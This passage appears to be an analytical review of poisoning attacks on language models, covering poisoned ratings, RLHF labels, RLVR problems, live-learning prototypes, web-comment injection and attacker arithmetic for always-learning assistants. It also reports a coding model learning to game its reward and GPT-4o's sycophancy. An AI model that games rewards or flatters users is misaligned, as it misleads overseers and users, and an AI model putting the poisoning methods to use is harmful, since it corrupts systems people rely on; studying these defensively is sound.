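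However, the model chose the false headlines 34% of the time with no poison at all. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to make things up about finance, and they regard the test as conservative because the attack had to overcome a noisy baseline. It is at least as plausible that the baseline made the attack easier, since a model that already tends to choose such headlines should be easier to push than one that rejects them. The attack also worked better here than on the invented animal, which fits that explanation.

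Hillel and colleagues' explanation for the weak effect of clean ratings is that unrelated data does little to contradict the poison. Others have explained the weak effect of clean documents in much the same way. The clean data in this study was general-purpose feedback, without large numbers of honest people asking about the same headlines and voting for accurate answers. An attacker would face such votes on a popular subject, but an obscure or invented one would attract few of them.

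### Results in free text

People usually ask an assistant open questions and read its answers. Hillel and colleagues also tested this kind of use, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer showed the planted content. In the table, KTO and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) are the two training methods.

| Planted content | What the attacker could do | Training method | Poisoned items | Multiple choice | Free text |
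|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Write the answers | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompt and rate | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% | Normal answers returned |
| False financial news | Prompt and rate | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% | Normal answers returned |
| Insecure code | Prompt and rate | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | Prompt and rate | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
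| False facts | Prompt and rate | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |

For false facts, the attack mostly failed. The researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 items with poison shares of 10%, 30% and 40%, which meant up to 2,000 poisoned ratings, and the model went back to its original answers. False facts appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings, half of the dataset, and then in 16% of answers. An ordinary user is unlikely to control that large a share of the ratings. Hillel and colleagues expect that more poison would close the gap, but one preliminary result is weak evidence for this.

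The multiple-choice and free-text scores also come from models trained in different ways. For the free-text tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing. In other fine-tuning experiments, lower learning rates raised the number of poisoned samples needed, so the change may explain some of the failure, but probably not all of it, because an attacker who could write the answers reached 93% in free text. Limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings seems to have made a large difference.

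Insecure code was the exception. The planted flaw switched off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server, which would let someone intercept the data. With 200 poisoned ratings, the flaw appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks, slightly more often than the model chose it in the multiple-choice test. Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned ratings can more easily make a model favour something it already knows how to do than make it accept a new fact that contradicts its knowledge. The flaw is also a single short setting, which may be easier to learn than a false story about an animal.

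The effects under DPO were small, at 11%, and 5% in free text. Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. Since DPO needs pairs of answers, a developer who trains on side-by-side comparisons may be harder to attack than one who trains on single ratings, although this evidence covers only one model and one invented animal.

### Preferring an answer without writing it

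A second DPO experiment suggests why the effects might be so small. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In those pairs, the preferred answer expressed an unprompted negative view of AI, and the trigger was the topic of AI. The attacker wrote the poisoned data and so was in a stronger position than an ordinary user.

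After training, one model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one on 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and the other did so on 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, the first model wrote negative answers only 30% of the time and the second only 7%, up from 1% for both before the poisoned training.

DPO rewards a model for making one answer more likely relative to another, which it can do without making either likely. Suppose the poisoned answer has a probability of one in a million and the normal answer one in ten million. The poisoned answer is ten times as likely as the normal one, but the model will almost never write it because other answers are far more likely than both. Part of the difference in this experiment could simply be because the models had trained on the pairs and had never seen the new prompts. Still, a model can have a high multiple-choice score while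 rarely showing the behaviour in normal use.

### Poisoned labels and a separate reward model

The older and more elaborate form of preference training uses ratings indirectly. The developer first uses them to train a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) usually refers to this method.

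Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the data labellers. The attacker submits harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The aim is a backdoor that makes the finished assistant obey any harmful request containing the trigger. The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger to existing conversations and swapping the labels, and they tested the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

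A small number of poisoned labels corrupted the reward model. An unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After training on data with 0.5% of the labels poisoned, or 212 conversations, it did so in only 42.5% of triggered pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, so it favoured the harmful answer. With 5% poisoned, the figure fell to 28%, and poisoning more labels had little further effect.

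Corrupting the finished assistant took ten times as many poisoned conversations as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared at both model sizes only when about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100 conversations, were poisoned. A narrower backdoor that covered only requests about murder worked at 3%.

The extra stage probably increases the number of poisoned labels needed because the attacker has no direct control over it. The attacker's labels shape the reward model, but reinforcement learning can reward a harmful answer only if the assistant produces one, which a model that starts out safe will rarely do. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poisoned labels help the attacker by making the reward model more confident about the trigger and by putting more triggered prompts into the second stage.

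That second benefit depends on the developer using the same prompts in both stages, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. If the developer used new prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger might never appear in that stage, and the attack would presumably need more poison or fail. They also suspect that RLHF resists false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest people.

Their results contain some evidence against a constant count. Poisoning 3% of the data succeeded if the model was trained on it twice, but the backdoor was weaker than one from a single pass with 5% poisoned. This was despite more exposure to poisoned prompts, about 2,550 times over two passes at 3% compared with about 2,130 in one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this to suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned samples. However, they never changed the size of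 the dataset, and training on the same 1,280 prompts twice may teach less than training on 2,130 different ones.

Applying these figures to a current assistant requires knowing how its developer uses ratings. OpenAI said its April 2025 update, which made the model flattering, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. That sounds closer to Rando and Tramèr's setup than to training directly on rated answers.

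### PoisonBench's comparison of 22 models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested how much vulnerability to poisoned preferences varies between models by training 22 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with DPO. The attacker in the main test could rewrite answers, so the results are better evidence about the models than about what a user could achieve.

In that test, Fu and colleagues altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned a target, either a company or a political subject, whenever the trigger was present. They then counted how often the models mentioned the target in free text. Across four targets, the trigger raised this rate by an average of less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable one. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase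 was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, while in the Yi-1.5 family the larger of two models was more resistant.

A second attack is closer to what a user could do. In 5% of the pairs, Fu and colleagues added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, but left both answers unchanged. The trigger then lowered an automatic helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while the honesty score never fell by more than 12. A user who compares two answers in a chat window could submit labels like these, but would have to take whatever answers came up, whereas the researchers chose which pairs to swap from an existing dataset.

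The choice of trigger could matter more than anything else. An everyday sentence as the trigger raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B mentioned one target company by 5.6 points, while an out-of-place phrase raised it by 93.6 points in the same attack. The reason may be that ordinary wording in the clean data competes with the trigger, which might also happen with poisoned documents. A single poison count for preference training as a whole would therefore mean very little, even for one model and one planted behaviour.

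Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5%. For the same model and company, and the everyday trigger, they fitted this equation, where *s* is the share as a fraction:

ln(frequency of mentions) = 143.37*s* − 7.41

The equation gives a frequency of about 4.5% at a poison share of 3%, and about 79% at 5%. Tiny amounts have almost no effect in this case, since the equation gives 0.07% at a share of 0.1% and 0.06% with no poison. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' reading of the trend as a sign that even tiny amounts of poison can change a model substantially. Because the dataset stayed the same size throughout, the equation cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share.

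### Poisoning without ratings

Two experiments from 2026 removed the rating. The first used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer to, for example, a mathematics problem is correct, so there is no human judgement to falsify. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the problems and let the model write every response.

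Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned problems to training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000. Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the success rate on harmful requests containing the trigger rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. These results are for free-text answers, and a request counted as a success if any of eight tries produced a harmful answer, so the rate for a single try would be lower. The attack worked about equally well when they varied the amount of clean data and kept the number of poisoned problems fixed. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on answers written by the attacker had a similar effect with only about 50 samples, and poisoned human feedback was the least effective method.

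Of the experiments in which the attacker never writes the model's answer, this one most closely matches the document experiments. But the attacker did supply finished training problems with their correct solutions, and picked the most effective ones by trying them on other models first. Someone chatting with an assistant could do this only if the developer turned users' requests into training problems with answers a program can check.

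In the second experiment, reported in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a small set of extra weights that changed after each user message, so the models learned during the conversation. The attacker could only send chat messages. The researchers also sent the same messages to a copy of each model with fixed weights, to separate the effect of learning from that of ordinary persuasion.

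After eleven updates, the learning models were more likely to answer a harmful request. The attack success rate was 13 percentage points higher on a single try, averaged over the four models, and 22 points higher when one success in ten tries counted. Most of the increase disappeared when the researchers updated the weights on unrelated or harmless text instead. So a person with only chat access can weaken a model's safety training through weight updates, at least on models of this size.

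The damage was mostly limited to the attacker's own conversation. The service discarded the extra weights at the end of each session, and even before then they had little effect on other subjects. In one model, tested without the earlier conversation, the changed weights raised the single-try success rate from 1% to 8% on the request the attacker had prepared for, but only to about 2% on other harmful requests. Feng and colleagues did not mix in other people's messages, so their experiment does not measure dilution, which would matter more in a product that let such changes build up across users.

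### Whether the count stays constant for ratings

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, with several poison counts and repeated runs. The closest equivalent for ratings is the false-news test by Hillel and colleagues, which used up to 10,000 clean items. It used one small model and measured only which of two statements the model chose. The planted claim had no trigger, so the test does not show how many ratings a backdoor would need.

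A near-constant count is therefore a reasonable guess for ratings when the clean feedback is unrelated to the attacker's subject. It fits the false-news result and the reinforcement learning experiment with checkable problems. No experiment has tested it for free-text answers shaped by ratings alone. The strongest free-text result, insecure code in 60% of solutions, comes from a single mixture of 200 poisoned and 1,800 clean items, so it cannot show whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned items or a certain share.

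It is also unclear how much honest users' ratings would counteract the attack, since many users would not notice insecure code in a program that ran. Sincere ratings do not always favour safe behaviour, either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively to answers that broke the model's safety rules.

Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly cheap experiment that keeps the 200 insecure-code ratings fixed, increases the clean ratings from 2,000 to 200,000, and counts how often the flaw appears in code the model writes freely. Repeating the test with a separate reward model, and with some honest votes on the same coding tasks, would show whether either makes the attack harder as the service grows.

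## What deployed assistants learn from, and what outsiders can insert

An attack through chats or ratings can work only if the developer trains on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reserve the right to train on conversations with their consumer assistants, usually by default, but they do not disclose in their terms how many conversations they use or how they select them. Their main assistants appear to keep the same weights between releases. Cursor retrains its coding models on live use several times a day.

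### Training on consumer chats

These are the companies' rules for personal accounts:

| Company | Default for adults | How to opt out | What a rating allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On | A setting, or temporary chats | Training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | Users must choose, but the setting reportedly came switched on | A setting, or incognito chats | Training on the whole conversation |
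| Google | On, as of March 2025 | A setting, or temporary chats | Training on up to the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| Meta | On | Reportedly only in Brazil and Europe, as of 2024 | Not stated, though Facebook collects feedback |

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, and opting out protects only new conversations.

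When Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, it gave existing users until October 8 to decide whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Users had to choose in order to keep using Claude after that date, according to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that Anthropic had turned the setting on by default. Users still controlled the setting in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

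What Gemini learns from users depends on a setting called Keep Activity, described in the August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In March 2025, when the setting had a different name, Google turned it on by default for users aged 18 or over.

Meta's position is harder to establish. Its statement on training data lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source and mentions no way to opt out. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could refuse, but that anyone could delete their conversations with the chatbot, and Meta said it would leave deleted conversations out of future training. A copy of Meta's objection form covers interactions with its AI as well as public posts. But Hamburg's data protection authority advises that people who object can still use the chatbot, and that Meta says it trains on those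 interactions, so it is unclear how much an objection protects later chats. On ratings, Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) found that Facebook's privacy policy covers the collection of prompts, responses and feedback.

Opt-outs do little to stop poisoning, because an attacker would leave training switched on. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, it makes little difference how many honest users opt out.

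### What else enters with a conversation

Rating a response thumbs up or down can make data available for training that a user's settings would otherwise exclude. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists such feedback as a ground for training separate from the user's general permission. When Keep Activity is off, feedback to Google also includes any files and connected-app data from the chats it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data by default, but a rating can change this too. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats that business users report through the thumbs buttons.

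A conversation can also include text that neither the user nor the assistant wrote. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the data used for training includes data from the company's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, but excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the chat. Someone who never uses an assistant might therefore get text into its training data by writing a web page or document that a user pastes into a chat.

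Google may also train on chats that users import from other AI services. Gemini did not generate the answers in those chats, so an attacker might be able to supply them as well as the prompts.

A poisoned sample remains available for training as long as the developer stores it. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user permits training, and for 30 days otherwise. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have seen them. A poisoned conversation could presumably enter several training runs during that time, unless the developer uses only recent data.

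Privacy measures may make coordinated poisoning harder to trace. Anthropic removes the link to a user's account before it uses a chat for training, and Google does so before sending chats to outside reviewers. If a company looked for suspicious patterns only after this step, it could not tell that 200 unusual conversations came from one person, but it could still run that check before removing the link.

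Human review might also remove some poison, or at least the answers an attacker wanted. Google's reviewers assess a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful responses and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. An attacker's prompt could therefore remain in the training data but be paired with a different answer.

### Fixed weights and frequent releases

The leading assistants do not seem to learn from a conversation while it is happening. In early 2026 Transformer reported that a frontier model's weights stay frozen after deployment, so praising the model during a chat does not change them. Nothing in the four companies' data terms suggests otherwise. Meta describes adding data to its training datasets on a "rolling, ongoing basis", which it can do without changing a model already in use.

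However, a model can change without getting a new name. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Each involved new training after pretraining. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout that year therefore used several sets of weights, any of which could have reflected recent user feedback.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning to include updates to stored information, weights or both, so a system described this way may not change its weights. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) keep their weights frozen and save what they learn in a separate store. Different models could use the same store, which makes it useful to an organisation but could also spread a bad entry from one model to another.

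### Coding tools that train on live use

Cursor is the clearest public example of a product that trains almost continuously on its users' reactions. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues reported that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. They noted that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

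The speed is partly a requirement of the training method, which estimates how to improve the current model from users' reactions to that model's own suggestions. Once the weights change, those are reactions to an older version, so Cursor has to release the new model and collect more. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often. Jackson and colleagues describe no tests between training and release for Tab.

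Cursor updates Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in five-hour cycles that each use billions of tokens from user interactions. The company runs tests on each new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases the version if they show no significant decline. In a live comparison among users, the updates increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

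Even without an attacker, training on live feedback produced behaviour the developers did not want. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score. The developers saw through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

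They argue that real users make such behaviour harder to hide, because people trying to get work done notice when a model isn't helping. That is reasonable for a model that stops editing code, but less reassuring for a backdoor that leaves ordinary work intact and appears only with a rare trigger, because it would give users and the company's monitoring little to detect. The posts on Tab and Composer do not discuss malicious users.

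Frequent updates could help an attacker, who could see within hours whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one. But Cursor trains mostly on reactions to the current version, so a poisoned interaction probably contributes to only one cycle, and later training on other people's data may start to erase its effect. Composer's training also needs large batches because the feedback is noisy. In the pretraining experiments, packing more poison into one batch was less effective than spreading it over several updates. An attacker would probably have to keep contributing, which would give the developer more chances to notice.

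### Prototypes that learn while running

Some research systems update even faster. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of "continual learning as a service". A developer connects an application to it as to any other chat model. The system stores the model's interactions, trains a LoRA adapter on them in the background and loads the new weights into the running model. The published procedure doesn't include a safety test before the system loads the new weights.

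The researchers tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters in 100 scenarios. In each scenario, another model tried over several messages to persuade it to break its operator's rules. A program checked whether it had followed the rules and rewarded it accordingly. Before training, the model resisted 27.2% of the time. The best of three training methods raised this to 75.2%. When the researchers instead put earlier examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, the model resisted 24.1% of the time.

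The result shows that live updates can make a model harder to manipulate, at least when the reward is reliable. The attacker could send hostile messages but could not change how the program scored the replies. A user who clicks thumbs up controls the score, so the experiment does not show how the system would handle poisoned ratings.

The system keeps each interaction in a buffer so that later updates can reuse it and learn more from it. One training method worked best when interactions were kept for up to 25 updates, and the strongest method tolerated 50. If the buffer contained a poisoned conversation, the model could train on it several times, so a small number of submissions might have a larger effect than in Cursor's system.

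Google has explored another design, Titans. In it, according to Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights when something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. HOPE, a later Google model that can modify itself, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant has. Neither design shows what would happen if millions of users shared the changing weights.

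### Tay and the GPT-4o update

In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, which shows how quickly strangers can change a system that updates from their messages in real time. Tay did not have a backdoor, because its offensive behaviour was public and required no secret trigger, and it was a much simpler system than a current assistant.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is more relevant to current practice. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

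In its longer account, OpenAI said that it combines several rewards during reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the new reward based on users' ratings, which seemed useful on its own, combined with the update's other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found that the assistant's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

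OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release it. The same preference for agreeable answers may have distorted both the training and the user trial meant to check it.

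The problem was clear within two days of the full release. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the older version, which took about 24 hours. The company later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

This episode shows that user ratings can contribute to a harmful change in a leading assistant and that the change can pass the developer's tests. It isn't evidence that a few hundred ratings could be enough, because the signal combined feedback from a very large number of people and OpenAI had made other changes too. The behaviour was also visible in ordinary conversations, so it was far easier to find than a backdoor would be. Restoring an old version solved the problem because OpenAI knew which update had caused it.

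None of these accounts of Tay, GPT-4o and Cursor documents anyone planting a backdoor through user data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it.

### Planted web text that reaches training data

Researchers can more easily measure how much planted text gets through on the open web than in user data. Early work focused on sources an attacker knew a developer would use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could poison datasets by editing Wikipedia or buying expired web domains. Some datasets list web addresses instead of supplying the files, so the new owner of a domain can choose what a developer downloads from it.

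Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comments on ordinary websites. They point out that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Their method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that planted text survives each step between a web page and the training data:

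P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes filters)

To estimate the first number, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with short questions and answers in their own copies of the pages, to avoid posting on live sites. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of these comments.

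Filtering removed far more. Rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages that contained a planted comment. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed an automated quality check, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters. The overall chance is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

That figure applies to a web page picked at random, which usually has no comments. Once a comment has appeared on a page, its chance of reaching the training data is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055). The filters did not seem to detect that the planted text was harmful. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. These filters evaluate whole pages, so a planted comment can get through because the article above it is well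 written.

Graf and colleagues also considered online advertisements, which let outsiders place content on many sites at once. They concluded that this route would not work, because Common Crawl saves pages before their advertisements load and so stores an empty space where a visitor would see an advertisement.

At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. This may underestimate the difficulty of posting, because the 3.4% figure counts pages where comments were visible, and some of those sites would block automated posts. The filtering rates come from one open set of filters, and leading developers may use stricter ones.

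The 250-document result may not apply to comments, because the poisoned documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas these comments averaged 37.5 words and sat inside pages about something else. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, the rewriting removed the material meant to cause gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. The gibberish backdoor, the simplest in the pretraining experiments, might therefore be one of the easiest to remove by accident.

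Graf and colleagues separately tested whether such text could affect a model. To create a general bias with no trigger, they pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with added text that favoured one company over a competitor. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring that company. When the added text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

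Fine-tuning on chat and safety examples removed most of that difference, leaving rates of 53.6% and 51.3%. Larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Even with a hundred times as much poison, the largest model was only 2.6 percentage points above the clean one after fine-tuning.

The amount of poison was also larger than the percentage suggests. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 comments of this length. The experiment shows that text from comments can bias a pretrained model, but it gives little reason to think that a few hundred comments would noticeably change a finished assistant.

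Graf and colleagues could estimate these probabilities because Common Crawl and the Dolma filters are public. Outsiders cannot do this for chats because companies select and filter them privately. A chat does not depend on web crawling, and its author can make sure the account permits training. The developer might then use nearly every eligible conversation or one in a million, so a chat's chance of inclusion could be much higher or much lower than the 4% for a comment already on a page.

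## What the counts imply for an always-learning assistant

If 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor however much clean text surrounds them, a few hundred poisoned conversations might do the same to an assistant that trains on its users' chats. This inference rests on four premises:

1. A small number of poisoned samples is enough to plant the behaviour.
2. Ordinary users can supply those samples.
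3. The samples get into the training data.
4. The effect lasts until someone uses it.

A single attack has to meet all four conditions, and no published attack has. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents, but the attacker wrote every word of them. Poisoned ratings made a model write insecure code, but nobody has checked how many poisoned ratings it would take if honest users rated far more answers.

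### A small number of samples is enough

The evidence for this premise is strongest for simple behaviours with a rare trigger, planted through samples that the attacker wrote in full. Experiments on more harmful behaviours, such as stealing passwords or running programs, suggest that an attacker would probably need more samples for those. The calculations below therefore use 250 samples as an example, not as an estimate for any real assistant.

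The near-constant count may not apply at all to an attacker who wants to make the assistant worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data of several language models and measured how much their perplexity rose on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

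Here *ε* is the poison share, and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers that varied with the model's size and the length of training. If *a* were 1, for example, using ten times as much total data would cut the damage from a fixed amount of poison to a tenth.

Each poisoned model trained on as many tokens as the clean model it was compared with, so the experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of its sample count. Still, the share can be expected to matter, because training minimises the average error over all the data, and the poison's weight in that average is its share. This averaging does little to weaken a backdoor, because clean text seldom contains the trigger. An attack that degrades every answer should therefore get harder as honest use grows, while planting a backdoor may not.

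### Ordinary users can supply them

Producing enough conversations is easy. Someone who had ten a day would reach 250 in 25 days. Controlling what the conversations teach is harder.

For their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues assumed the attacker was one of the outside contractors who supply training data, and they note that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than they have studied web poisoning. Unlike a contractor, a user has to get the assistant to produce the poisoned answer, and some attempts will fail. Hillel and colleagues measured success rates of 43% to 68% for false answers. At those rates, a user would need about 370 to 580 attempts to get 250 poisoned answers. If safety training made the assistant give the planted answer only 1% of the time, the user would need 25,000.

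Users do control their own messages, and a developer might train on those too. This teaches the model to predict what users write rather than how to reply, but it might still plant a behaviour. With one of Hu and colleagues' triggers, prose describing the planted behaviour worked better than sample conversations, and a user can type such prose into a chat however the assistant replies. Nobody has tested whether it would work as well in the smaller amounts of data that developers use after pretraining.

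### The samples get into the training data

Graf and colleagues calculate how many web pages an attacker must try by dividing the number of poisoned pages wanted in the training data by the inclusion probability. The same formula works for chats:

submissions needed = poisoned samples needed ÷ inclusion probability

Companies do not publish the inclusion probability for chats, so the numbers in the following examples are invented.

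If an attack needs a model to train on 250 poisoned conversations, and the developer uses half of the conversations users submit, the attacker must submit 250 ÷ 0.5 = 500. One person could do that in 50 days at ten a day.

Suppose users submit a billion conversations and the developer draws one million at random. Each conversation has a 0.1% chance of being included, so the attacker needs 250,000 submissions. If the number of conversations doubles and the developer still draws one million, that chance halves and the attacker needs 500,000.

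| Conversations submitted | Conversations used | Inclusion probability | Submissions needed for 250 | Attacker's share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 50% | 500 | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% | 250,000 | 0.025% |
| 2 billion | 1 million | 0.05% | 500,000 | 0.025% |
| 2 billion | 2 million | 0.1% | 250,000 | 0.0125% |

When a developer samples user conversations for training, the number of poisoned conversations an attacker must submit grows with the total submitted, even if the number needed in the training data is constant. If the developer draws a fixed number of conversations, *T*, and the attacker needs *n* of them to be poisoned, the attacker must supply a share *n*/*T* of everything submitted. For 250 out of a million, that share is 0.025%, however many people use the service. Honest users therefore protect the model in this case, because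 their chats compete with the poisoned ones for places in the training data.

In the last row of the table, the developer doubles the sample whenever use doubles, so the number of submissions an attacker needs stays the same and this protection stops growing. Whether growth helps or hinders an attacker who uses chats therefore depends on how fast the sample grows relative to use.

These are averages. An attacker who made exactly 500 submissions in the first example would have fewer than 250 included nearly half the time, and would need about 540 for a 95% chance of reaching 250. In the second example, the same chance requires about 277,000 submissions rather than 250,000. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the inclusion probability.

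Developers may also prefer some conversations to others. Suppose only one conversation in a hundred has a rating and the developer draws its million from those. Among a billion conversations, ten million have ratings, so each has a 10% chance of selection. An attacker who rated all of their own conversations would need 2,500 submissions instead of 250,000.

Data selection could also work against the attacker. If the developer removed near-duplicates, only a handful of 250 similar conversations might remain. Graf and colleagues assume that someone poisoning the web can run published filters on the text before posting it. A user cannot do this with a company's private filters, though frequent model updates might reveal something about what gets through.

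### The effect lasts until someone uses it

If a developer trains a model once and freezes the weights, a backdoor that survives to release will stay until the next version. An always-learning assistant keeps changing, so other people's data may gradually erase the backdoor while the attacker submits more poisoned samples to maintain it.

A simple formula shows how these could balance. Suppose each update includes *k* poisoned samples, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect carries over from one update to the next. If we measure the effect in fresh samples, it is *k* after the first update, *k* + *rk* after the second and *k* + *rk* + *r*²*k* after the third. The total approaches:

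*k*/(1 − *r*)

If an attacker gets ten poisoned samples into each update, again an invented number, the total approaches 100 when 90% of the effect carries over to the next update (*r* = 0.9) and 20 when half does (*r* = 0.5). If the backdoor needed the equivalent of 50 fresh samples, the attacker would reach that total at the seventh update in the first case and never in the second. To approach a total of 250, the attacker would need 25 poisoned samples in every update at *r* = 0.9, or 125 at *r* = 0.5. If each submission had a 0.1% chance of being included, getting even 25 samples into an update would take about 25,000 submissions.

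No experiment has shown that counts add up this way. The formula treats an old sample as a weakened new one and assumes that every update erases the same fraction. In Souly and colleagues' experiment with Pythia, the backdoor faded quickly at first and then more slowly, so a constant *r* chosen to match the early decline would exaggerate the later forgetting. Developers' efforts to preserve old skills could raise *r*, since *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* found that such efforts also helped preserve backdoors. If training rewarded the planted behaviour, *r* could exceed 1, and the total would grow even if the attacker stopped adding samples.

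Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether poison accumulates, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They tried to make four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and could poison both the fine-tuning data and the preference data that followed. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) produced a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero.

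Some of the effect remained beneath the surface. These are the results for the smallest model after preference training with DPO:

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

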